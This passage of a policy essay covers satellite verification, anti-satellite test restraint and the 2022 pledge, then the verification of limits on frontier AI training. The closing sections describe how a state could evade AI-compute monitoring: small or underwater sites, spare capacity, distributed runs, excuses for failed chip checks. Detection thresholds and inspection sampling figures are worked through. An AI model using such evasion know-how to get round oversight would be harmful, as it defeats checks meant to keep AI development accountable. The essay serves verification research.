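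The tacit arrangement became partly formal in 1972, in the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" and not to hide weapons from them. *The Space Review* explains that the phrase was a euphemism, mainly for satellites that both countries had operated for over a decade without publicly discussing them. The United States publicly acknowledged its photographic satellites only in 1978. *Space Security* points out that the promise in effect banned the use of any weapon against a whole category of satellites.

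Satellites also avoided much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in inspections. The superpowers were already photographing each other, so an agreement that relied on the same photographs revealed little more about either side's weaknesses.

The photographs could still help an attacker choose targets. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leaders remembered how German reconnaissance had preceded the devastating attack on their air force in 1941. In the 1960s the photographs were less useful against missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, because an attacker who knew where a silo was could not necessarily destroy it. More accurate missiles later made the same knowledge more dangerous. In *How Technology Changes Arms Control* (2021), Vaynman and Hodges discuss how newer technologies such as drones and small satellites may affect verification. Vaynman also wrote an article on the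 subject, "Better Monitoring and Better Spying".

Satellites could count missile launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. Improved monitoring made the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles possible, but the agreement limited only launchers. Both countries then used another new technology to get around the limit, fitting many of their missiles with several warheads each.

### What decides the direction

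How a new technology affects restraint depends largely on whether a state can hold back and still use the technology for what it values most. A submarine commander who followed the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning gave up surprise, the submarine's main advantage over a surface ship. But a government that left its rival's satellites alone could still use its own, and they were more likely to stay safe.

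Restraint also depends on whether both rivals rely on the technology to a similar degree. Germany needed submarines against Britain far more than Britain needed them against Germany, so limits on their use hurt Germany much more. The superpowers both had working photographic satellites within about two years of each other, and each would have lost by starting a contest to destroy them. Better monitoring can't make up for a large difference in dependence. Germany abandoned restraint in 1917 even though everyone could see that it was sinking merchant ships.

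These conditions can change while the technology stays much the same. The more one country's armed forces rely on satellites, the more a less dependent rival can gain from weapons that destroy them.

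## Anti-satellite tests from the 1980s to the 2022 declarations

From September 1986 to January 2007, no state destroyed an object in orbit to test a weapon. Over the next fifteen years China, the United States, India and Russia each did so once, and the others quickly learned of it. In 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more such tests. More than thirty states have since made the same promise, but China, Russia and India have not.

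### Two ways to attack a satellite

A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that climbs from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to meet a satellite as it passes overhead. The missile usually releases a small vehicle that steers itself into the satellite and destroys it by collision, according to Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), which describes this as the usual modern design. The vehicle never moves fast enough to stay in orbit, so it falls back to Earth if it misses. The attack takes minutes, and satellites that monitor the heat of missile launches will almost certainly detect it.

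A co-orbital weapon enters orbit and then manoeuvres towards its target, which can take hours or months. Once close, it might explode, ram the satellite, jam its signals or drag it off course. A spacecraft sent to inspect or refuel a satellite approaches in much the same way. *U.S. Co-Orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (Secure World Foundation, 2024) describes SAINT, a programme in which the US Air Force planned to use this similarity. SAINT would have examined satellites from as close as 50 feet, and the Air Force hoped to arm a later version with explosive rockets. The programme ended in 1962 before anything flew.

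Both kinds of attack can leave fragments that nobody has a practical way to remove. How long they stay up depends mainly on altitude, because traces of air slow them until they fall and burn. At 250 kilometres the air brings most fragments down within days or weeks, but at 850 kilometres it is so thin that they can circle for decades or longer. A collision also throws some fragments into higher orbits, but they still dip back to roughly the altitude of the collision on each circuit, so those from a low test keep passing through denser air.

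| Destructive direct-ascent test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | How long the debris lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 13 September 1985 | 555 km | 285 | Nearly 19 years |
| China, 11 January 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | More than 2,500 pieces still in orbit after 18 years |
| United States, 20 February 2008 | 240–270 km | 174 | Most gone within two days |
| India, 27 March 2019 | About 300 km | More than 100 | About three years |
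| Russia, 15 November 2021 | About 500 km | More than 1,800 | Most gone within five years |

The figures for China come from Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) and a later briefing by the same organisation. The altitude of India's test comes from the website Orbital Radar. Trackable pieces are generally larger than about 10 centimetres, but smaller ones can also wreck a satellite.

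All the tests together have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 were still in orbit according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). The Chinese and Russian tests produced more than three quarters of the total. About nine tenths of the pieces still in orbit seem to come from the Chinese test, which leaves only a few hundred from all the others combined. Most of the Russian debris must therefore have fallen already, although the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had warned that it would threaten satellites "for decades to come".

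### The first moratorium and the lull

Between 1968 and 1982 the Soviet Union tested a co-orbital weapon that flew close to its target and exploded. Debris from one target, Cosmos 248, was still in orbit 54 years later, according to an infographic by Secure World Foundation (2022). In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others also refrained. He gave up little in the short term, because the Soviet Union already had a working weapon, while the United States had retired its nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles in the 1970s and had not yet tested their successor.

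That successor was a missile launched from an F-15 fighter. In September 1985 it destroyed Solwind, an ageing American research satellite. Moscow had warned beforehand that such a test would release it from its promise, but it did not resume testing. Congress then barred further tests of the missile against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from testing, and in 1986 President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* recounts. For a few years, then, each side's restraint depended on the other's conduct. Reagan wanted to continue testing, so this was restraint in the strict sense, at least on the American side.

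The ban had gaps. In August and September 1986 the Air Force twice fired the missile with its heat-seeking sensor pointed at a star, to test its tracking without aiming at an object in orbit. Between those two tests, on 5 September, the American missile-defence organisation launched two spacecraft on one rocket and steered them into each other. This is the one real exception among the destructive tests, a co-orbital interception that destroyed both craft but that the government presented as a missile-defence experiment. The debris soon fell because the collision took place at a low altitude.

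The Reagan administration cancelled the F-15 missile in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons, and the Soviet Union collapsed three years later. The quiet of the 1990s therefore probably owed more to lack of interest than to restraint. A few tests took place, but they destroyed nothing. The US Army aimed a laser at an American satellite in 1997. China flew a new interceptor without a known target in 2005 and sent another close past a satellite in February 2006. The Secure World Foundation notes that nobody outside China knows whether the second interceptor was supposed to hit, so the lull may have lasted until 2007 only because it missed.

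### Why the lull ended

Poor visibility did not cause the breakdown. The New York Times reported in April 2007 that American intelligence had watched China's earlier tests and its preparations for the next one, and that officials had decided not to raise it with Beijing until afterwards. China's government took twelve days to confirm destroying one of its own weather satellites, but nobody seriously doubted who was responsible. Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju write in the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) that attribution of such tests is undisputed. Of the stages from effect to punishment described in the section on deniability, only punishment was in doubt. The United States protested that the test was inconsistent with the "spirit of cooperation" in civil space but imposed no serious penalty.

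The threat of a reply in kind was also weak, because China had much less to lose in orbit. In 2007 the United States operated roughly half the world's working satellites and its armed forces relied on them for communications, navigation and targeting, while China had a few dozen. In the second section's worked example, a state loses 2 in each later period if restraint collapses. If it would lose only 0.2 in each later period, because few of its own satellites are at risk, the total future loss is worth 1.8 today. That is less than the 2 it gains at once by cheating, even if detection is certain.

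Missile defence made anti-satellite weapons easier to build, because the same rockets, sensors and guidance that hit a warhead in space can hit a satellite. The satellite is usually the easier target because it follows a predictable path, carries no decoys and gives the attacker time to prepare. As a rough rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists essay, a missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres can lift it to about 1,000 kilometres if it flies straight up. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and expanded its interceptor force. This gave China a stronger motive to threaten the satellites that such defences use, and made it harder to write any later rule against anti-satellite weapons that did not also restrict missile defence.

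In February 2008 the United States demonstrated the overlap between missile defence and anti-satellite weapons when a navy cruiser used an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor, to destroy a failed American spy satellite. Officials said they wanted to keep its tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, though many outsiders suspected a reply to China. The navy had changed the software of three interceptors for the task, and Secure World Foundation points out that no adversary can verify whether it has changed others. Most of the debris burned up within 48 hours, according to Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022), so the United States could show the same ability as China with much less damage to satellites.

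New entrants also contributed to the breakdown. The arrangement of the 1980s was between Washington and Moscow, and China had neither joined it nor gained anything from it. By 2019 India had its own reason to test, because Indian strategists feared that a future treaty would allow weapons only to states that had already tested, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done with nuclear weapons. States that expect a rule can therefore be prompted to do what it is meant to prevent before it takes effect. India chose a low-altitude target, which suggests that criticism of the Chinese test had influenced how India tested but had not stopped it from testing.

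No stated rule prohibited any of these tests. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that reach orbit from the ground. American policy in 2006 opposed new legal limits on activities in space, so the United States had little basis for accusing China of breaking one with its 2007 test. A clear rule would have made that test more politically damaging, but probably not enough to outweigh China's interest in a weapon against American satellites. Unequal dependence on satellites best explains the 2007 test. It explains Russia's 2021 test less well, because Russia had long used military satellites and the Soviet Union had shown decades earlier that it could destroy one.

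### What the United States promised in 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, which she called dangerous. The Russian test five months earlier had forced astronauts on the International Space Station to shelter from debris, and in June 2022 the station had to move to avoid another piece.

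The 2022 American pledge covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from Earth. The United States may still develop such weapons, deploy them and use them in war. It may also test a missile by flying it past a satellite without hitting it, or test a spacecraft that rams another. Secure World Foundation lists more than thirty known or suspected American direct-ascent tests since 1959, and the pledge would have forbidden only the two that created debris, in 1985 and 2008.

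The narrow wording avoids the question of what counts as a space weapon, which governments have argued about for decades because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. The Lowy Institute article argues that governments do not need a definition to recognise a missile test that shatters an object in orbit. American trackers had counted more than 1,500 fragments on the day of the Russian test. The commitment is therefore as simple as Schelling's "no gas" and easy to check. The wording also let the United States keep its missile-defence interceptors, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons themselves would have endangered.

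On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to join the United States in committing not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. The United States, which sponsored the resolution, was the only one of the four countries that had carried out such tests to vote for it.

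Far fewer states have made the pledge than voted for it. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 by October 2023, including the United States. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* put the total at 38 in January 2025. Some developing countries told Sooi that they lacked the expertise to judge what a commitment would involve. He interviewed about nine governments, including China's and Russia's but none that had abstained, so his interviews are a better guide to the opponents' case than to that of India, which abstained.

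Opponents complained that the resolution was too narrow and that states should negotiate a binding treaty first. Since 2008 China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. It would block American interceptors in orbit, but it barely addresses the development of ground-launched missiles, which both countries have tested. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) recounts the United States' reply that the draft lacks a proper definition of a space weapon and adequate means of verification. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers rules only where it would give up little. Much the same was true of Andropov's promise in 1983. India has long said that it prefers a binding agreement, which would also give it a say in the terms.

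### The attacks that the pledge does not cover

States can also disable a satellite by jamming its signals, sending its users false ones, blinding its sensors with a laser, breaking into the computers that control it, or moving another spacecraft close enough to interfere. None of these methods needs to create debris, and some are reversible. According to the Secure World Foundation's 2026 report, states are using only non-destructive methods in current wars. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) describes Russia, Iran and others jamming and sending false signals "at scale".

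These methods are also harder to attribute. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of ground terminals on the commercial satellite network KA-SAT. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia in May, eleven weeks later, whereas they had blamed it for the missile test of November 2021 on the day of the test.

The purpose of a close approach between satellites can be hard to judge. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese satellite out of its orbit. This was useful debris removal, but the same craft could presumably remove someone else's working satellite. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation says that outsiders can usually see where a satellite is but find it harder to tell what it is for. This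 uncertainty can produce false alarms. In March 2025 American officials accused China of practising "dogfighting" in space. Raju objects that the five spacecraft involved were all Chinese and that their manoeuvres were not evidence of preparation for combat. International law does not clearly require states to keep a distance from each other's satellites or to give notice before approaching them.

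Unlike the other substitutes for missile tests, Russia's alleged nuclear weapon would do more damage than any such test. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a device that could destroy many satellites with one explosion in space. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN resolution that called on states not to develop or deploy such weapons. In November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. NATO officials have not publicly confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*.

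An American nuclear test 400 kilometres up in 1962 disabled several satellites over the following months. A Russian nuclear explosion in orbit would endanger Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones, which makes it a poor weapon for a limited war. It would appeal mainly to a government that expected American satellites to do it more harm than the loss of its own. Launching such a weapon into orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty, but other governments could not prove what the satellite carried, even though they could easily track it.

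The 2022 pledge probably caused little of this shift. States were jamming satellites long before then, and Russia and China never accepted the pledge. Jamming and hacking are more useful in most conflicts because they can deny an enemy a service for a few hours without endangering the attacker's own satellites or openly destroying another state's property.

### Does the pledge restrain anyone?

On a sceptical reading, the pledge bans only tests that its adherents no longer need. Most of the states that joined have never had a missile suitable for such tests. The United States demonstrated its own in 2008 and can keep practising against missile targets, whose debris does not normally stay in orbit. The Federation of American Scientists essay argues that Washington would be unlikely to have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime. China also seems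 to no longer need destructive tests. Three years to the day after it destroyed a satellite in 2007, it tested an interceptor and described the exercise as missile defence. It has not destroyed a satellite since the 2007 test.

On a more favourable reading, a rule that prevents one debris-producing test like China's does more for the safety of satellites than a rule against many acts of jamming. States would also give up little by accepting it, which Korda and Raju treat as a reason for everyone to do so. The benefit is growing because orbits are more crowded than in 2007. Nearly 17,000 satellites were active in December 2026, according to tracking data in Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?*. China now operates many more satellites than it did in 2007, so it has more to lose from debris.

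The two readings are compatible. A rule can require little sacrifice and still prevent a great deal of harm, provided that the states most likely to cause the harm also observe it. Evidence that the pledge has changed any state's behaviour is harder to find. No state has carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since November 2021, but there were only four in the preceding fifteen years. If tests occurred at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none. Eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, with no pledge in place.

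The line may at least have some influence on states now building weapons. Germany is investing heavily in ways to disrupt hostile satellites, but the head of its space command has said it will not field weapons in orbit that could create debris, according to The Straits Times' *US orbital weapons acknowledgement a "landmark" move, US Space Command official says*. This position extends the line from missiles fired from Earth to destructive weapons in space, while leaving Germany free to use jammers and lasers.

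### Space weapons in late 2026

The United States has not withdrawn its pledge, but it has stopped promoting it. In testimony in May 2025, a Pentagon official warned against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action". In October 2025 the United States called for non-binding measures that preserve "freedom to operate in outer space" in a statement to a UN committee, and did not mention the pledge (United States, 2025). The United States and Israel then cast the only votes against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. In July 2026 an American delegate listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour, and the pledge was not among them. Congress never turned the pledge into law, so a president could abandon it at any time.

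President Trump ordered work on orbital interceptors for missile defence during the first week of his second term, as part of a system now called Golden Dome. Such an interceptor could also attack satellites, and the pledge's narrow wording would not prevent a test in which it destroyed one, because it would start from orbit. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that the system's space-based parts could cost up to $542 billion over twenty years, according to WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026), and many experts doubt that interceptors in orbit would work reliably.

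On 14 September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States already had weapons in orbit. He did not say what they were. Experts quoted in Mint think they are most likely jammers. An official at US Space Command said acknowledging the weapons would help deter attacks, but a rival that does not know what they can do may prepare for the worst. Russia responded by announcing it would propose a complete UN ban on weapons in space, according to TRT Haber's *Uzayda savaş tehlikesi*.

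In late October China tested a weapon in low orbit. Four unnamed sources described it to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*. One said the weapon belonged to a system that could strike a satellite with a missile or other projectile. Two said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. The Pentagon confirmed the test, while China's embassy in Washington said it was not aware of one. The 2022 pledge would not have barred this test even if China had joined it, because the weapon was already in orbit and apparently destroyed nothing.

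The same month, a Russian military satellite approached a satellite operated by the commercial company ICEYE US, in what analysts thought might be a rehearsal for an attack. By December Russia had told the United Nations that it would no longer provide information on its military satellites. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who noticed the change, says in Space.com's *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* that it violates a 1970s convention. Trackers can still find the satellites and infer that they are military, but they will have even less information for working out what the satellites are meant to do.

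## Hidden computing power and the observation of AI restraint

Hidden compute means AI chips and data centres that a rival does not know of or whose use it cannot determine. It can therefore include data centres that are easy to see. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city and show up clearly in satellite images, but outsiders cannot tell from the images whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Similarly, trackers can follow a Russian military satellite without learning what it is for.

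### What a state could hold back from

A state practising restraint in AI might refrain from building very large data centres, training a model beyond a certain size, letting AI systems automate AI research, or deploying a finished system. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running data through it on thousands of chips. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

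| Act | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Building very large data centres | Cleared land, buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small or disguised sites, and which chips are inside |
| Training above a size limit | Signs that a data centre is busy | Whether it is training, and how many operations a run has used |
| Letting AI automate AI research | Indirect signs, such as hiring and the pace of new models | Whether people or AI systems did the work |
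| Deploying a system | Any release to the public | Use inside a company, an army or an intelligence agency |

A limit on building data centres would be the easiest to check, because construction takes a long time in places that outsiders can watch. The naval powers could limit battleships between the wars for the same reason. But a construction limit would not restrain a state that already had enough data centres. A limit on automated research would be the hardest to check, because nothing changes outside the building when an AI system takes over an experiment from an employee. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, targeting covert projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the wider spread of the technology.

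### What outsiders can detect

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, relies mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Public lists of data centres vary in accuracy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on them. *Largest AI Data Center*, also by Epoch, estimates that Epoch's data covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The group looked for the largest sites first, so it doubts that it has missed many bigger ones.

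Cooling equipment helps reveal a data centre, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how this equipment becomes less distinctive as a site shrinks. They measure size in H100s, a unit of AI computing power named after an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

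Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres above about 10 MW, based on a single test of image-recognition software that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that wanted to hide a site would also disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips cannot be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

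Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A grid operator would notice a load of that size, but a foreign government might not have access to the operator's records. The load might also come from a cryptocurrency mine, since mines run steadily day and night too, and some American ones can draw up to 500 MW. A state could also avoid the grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts.

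In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found power and cooling manageable, and thought satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Maintenance would be much harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about once every half hour, and technicians could not reach the chips even to reseat a cable. Laying the power cables would also require specialised ships, and perhaps only 20 to 30 of these exist. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as a factory.

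Governments can also try to count chips. New ones are fairly easy to follow because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

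Counting the chips inside a country can also miss computing power that its companies rent abroad. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced chips and gets around export controls by using foreign cloud services.

People may be the best source of information about a site that looks ordinary from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) lists researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those who might talk. But involving many people does not guarantee a leak. The Soviet Union, for example, hid the scale of its vast biological weapons programme for years.

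Published models show what a developer can do, but only after it has done it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost it much less than comparable American models. Senior American officials said they were surprised, although DeepSeek was not hiding and many of the techniques it used were public.

### Why a known data centre reveals little about its work

Most of these limits would be hard to check even with a precise map of every data centre. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a harmless model requires the same hardware as training a forbidden one. The difference lies in the code and the data. Many of the same chips can also run finished models for customers or simulate the climate.

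Outsiders may not know who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the computing power, electricity capacity and cost of a Google data centre in Nebraska, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Elsewhere, several companies rent space in the same building. According to Lawfare, such shared sites account for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

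Heat can show that a data centre has started operating. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that a data centre's heat signature also shifts with its workload. Even if so, a change in total heat would not identify the workload that caused it.

Normal operation could also hide a large amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At a 1,000 MW site, the difference between 60 and 80 per cent is 200 MW, which is more than enough to run 100,000 H100s. A forbidden run could also replace permitted work without increasing the site's power use.

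### A secret training run in numbers

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as large as the biggest known runs of 2025 are thought to have been. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from other chips. If 100,000 of them work at 40 per cent of their maximum, they deliver

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

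The run then takes 5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network, the site draws about 140 MW.

This would have been one of the largest AI data centres in the world in mid-2024, but only about a seventh the size of the largest by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. At 40 per cent use, it could finish the same run in about ten days.

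Outsiders have already found a Chinese site of roughly the size in the example. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 98,000 H100-equivalents if the projection for Colossus 2 was right. But finding Horinger does not show that analysts would find a site that China had tried to disguise.

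Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026 to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 44 MW. If better training methods also triple efficiency in a year, a developer can match a year-old model with a third of the chips.

| To match the model in 145 days | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power at Omaha's projected 2028 ratio |
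|---|---|---|---|
| With the original methods | 100,000 | 140 MW | 44 MW |
| After efficiency triples once | 33,000 | 47 MW | 15 MW |
| After efficiency triples twice | 11,000 | 16 MW | 5 MW |

Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 50 per cent to these figures. Even with them, the site would fall below the 10 MW threshold after two such improvements if it used the newer hardware. A limit on the number of operations would also miss the improvement, because the later run would use only about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

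A stricter limit would be much easier to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. With chips running at 40 per cent of peak performance, a state would need about 79,000 H100s to reach the highest limit in a year, but only about 80 to reach the lowest. Those 80 would draw little more than 100 kilowatts, which is about what millions of ordinary commercial customers each use.

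A rival can also hide enough chips for the larger run when analysts' count is incomplete. If it has two million chips and analysts know the number to within 5 per cent, 100,000 could be missing from the count without anyone noticing. Epoch attributes about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China. An error of 5 per cent in that figure would be 56,000, enough to complete the original run in about 260 days. But a gap in the count would not prove that anyone had hidden chips, since some may have broken and others may be in warehouses.

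### Checks on the chips themselves

Shavit's paper is the starting point for much of the research on how a state could prove what its chips had done. It proposes a scheme with three parts. First, built-in software interrupts each chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding, and stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy so that the owner cannot change it later. Second, the owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings, which inspectors use to check that the declared run would have produced the stored weights. Third, governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

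Inspectors would need to look at only a small sample of chips. Let x be the share of declared chips taking part in a forbidden run, and s the chance that a chip in the run has stored incriminating weights. Inspecting one random chip then exposes the run with probability xs, and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − xs)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of success, n must be at least

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − xs)

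If chips store their weights once every ten days on average, a chip used for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding evidence. If 100,000 of two million declared chips are in the run and it has already passed the limit, inspectors need to examine only about 48 chips. If the run uses a third as many chips, they need to examine about 145.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the roughly 280 active at the IAEA in 2021, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together equal 30 million H100s. About 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025.

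Inspectors who sample chips from a list cannot catch a training run on chips missing from it. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features. His scheme would also exempt some chips at first, because the software cannot reliably tell training from other heavy computing. Inspectors would also need to act quickly, because a state could copy a finished model undetectably. They could set a lower threshold to catch a run before it finished, but they would then need to sample more chips.

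Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem between declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors must check that declared work really happened and followed the rules. They must also check that known data centres did nothing else and that no large clusters are missing from the declarations. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this:

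- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues judge that a state could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The three methods that depend on people could start sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work. They also note that a cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, the chance of detection that matters is 30 per cent. In the second section's worked example, a 30 per cent chance would sustain restraint at a temptation of 5 but not at 10.

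Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They reach this view under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, better algorithms rapidly reduce the computing needed, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work.

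Harack and colleagues propose using cryptography to limit how much an inspection exposes. A data centre would produce digital commitments, which fix a record of what it has computed without revealing the contents. The two states would then test the underlying data inside a neutral data centre that both had inspected, and only the results would leave it. This requires the inspected state's cooperation. They consider outside observation useful mainly for finding undeclared sites, and of limited use for learning what a rival's chips compute.

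Spreading a run across many sites would make it even harder for outsiders to observe. The 140 MW run could use fifteen sites of just under 10 MW each. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects training to spread by default across a thousand or more distant computers that escape monitoring. It is uncertain whether developers can train the largest models efficiently this way, and each extra site needs staff and equipment that could reveal it.

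Technical checks would also produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a failed check does not show what caused it. A cheater could blame a cosmic ray or a software fault. If inspectors accept such excuses too readily, cheating becomes safer, but if they treat every fault as cheating, restraint will not last long even between honest rivals.

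### Whether a frontier project could stay hidden

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold raises four observability problems with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. These problems apply equally to restraint.

Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of AI progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. His main example is DeepSeek. He adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. He also expects development to be spread over many laboratories and sites, each of which a rival would have to watch. Finally, he warns that the spying this requires can itself cause a crisis, partly because the same access would let a spy steal the rival's methods.

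These problems can lead to errors in both directions. Arnold imagines the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a rush towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) when China is only preparing a national cloud service. The United States could also overlook a new model design that gives China a decisive lead. A government that believed a single missed breach could be fatal might act on weak evidence, and its rival would know this.

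An essay published by West Point's Modern War Institute compares detecting the arrival of superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. Aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the test, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence.

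A common reply is that the most advanced AI projects are too large to hide. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training runs keep growing as they have, the largest could soon use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A secret project with 100,000 would then have only 4% of the leader's computing power, and one large enough to compete would need a huge site or many smaller ones.

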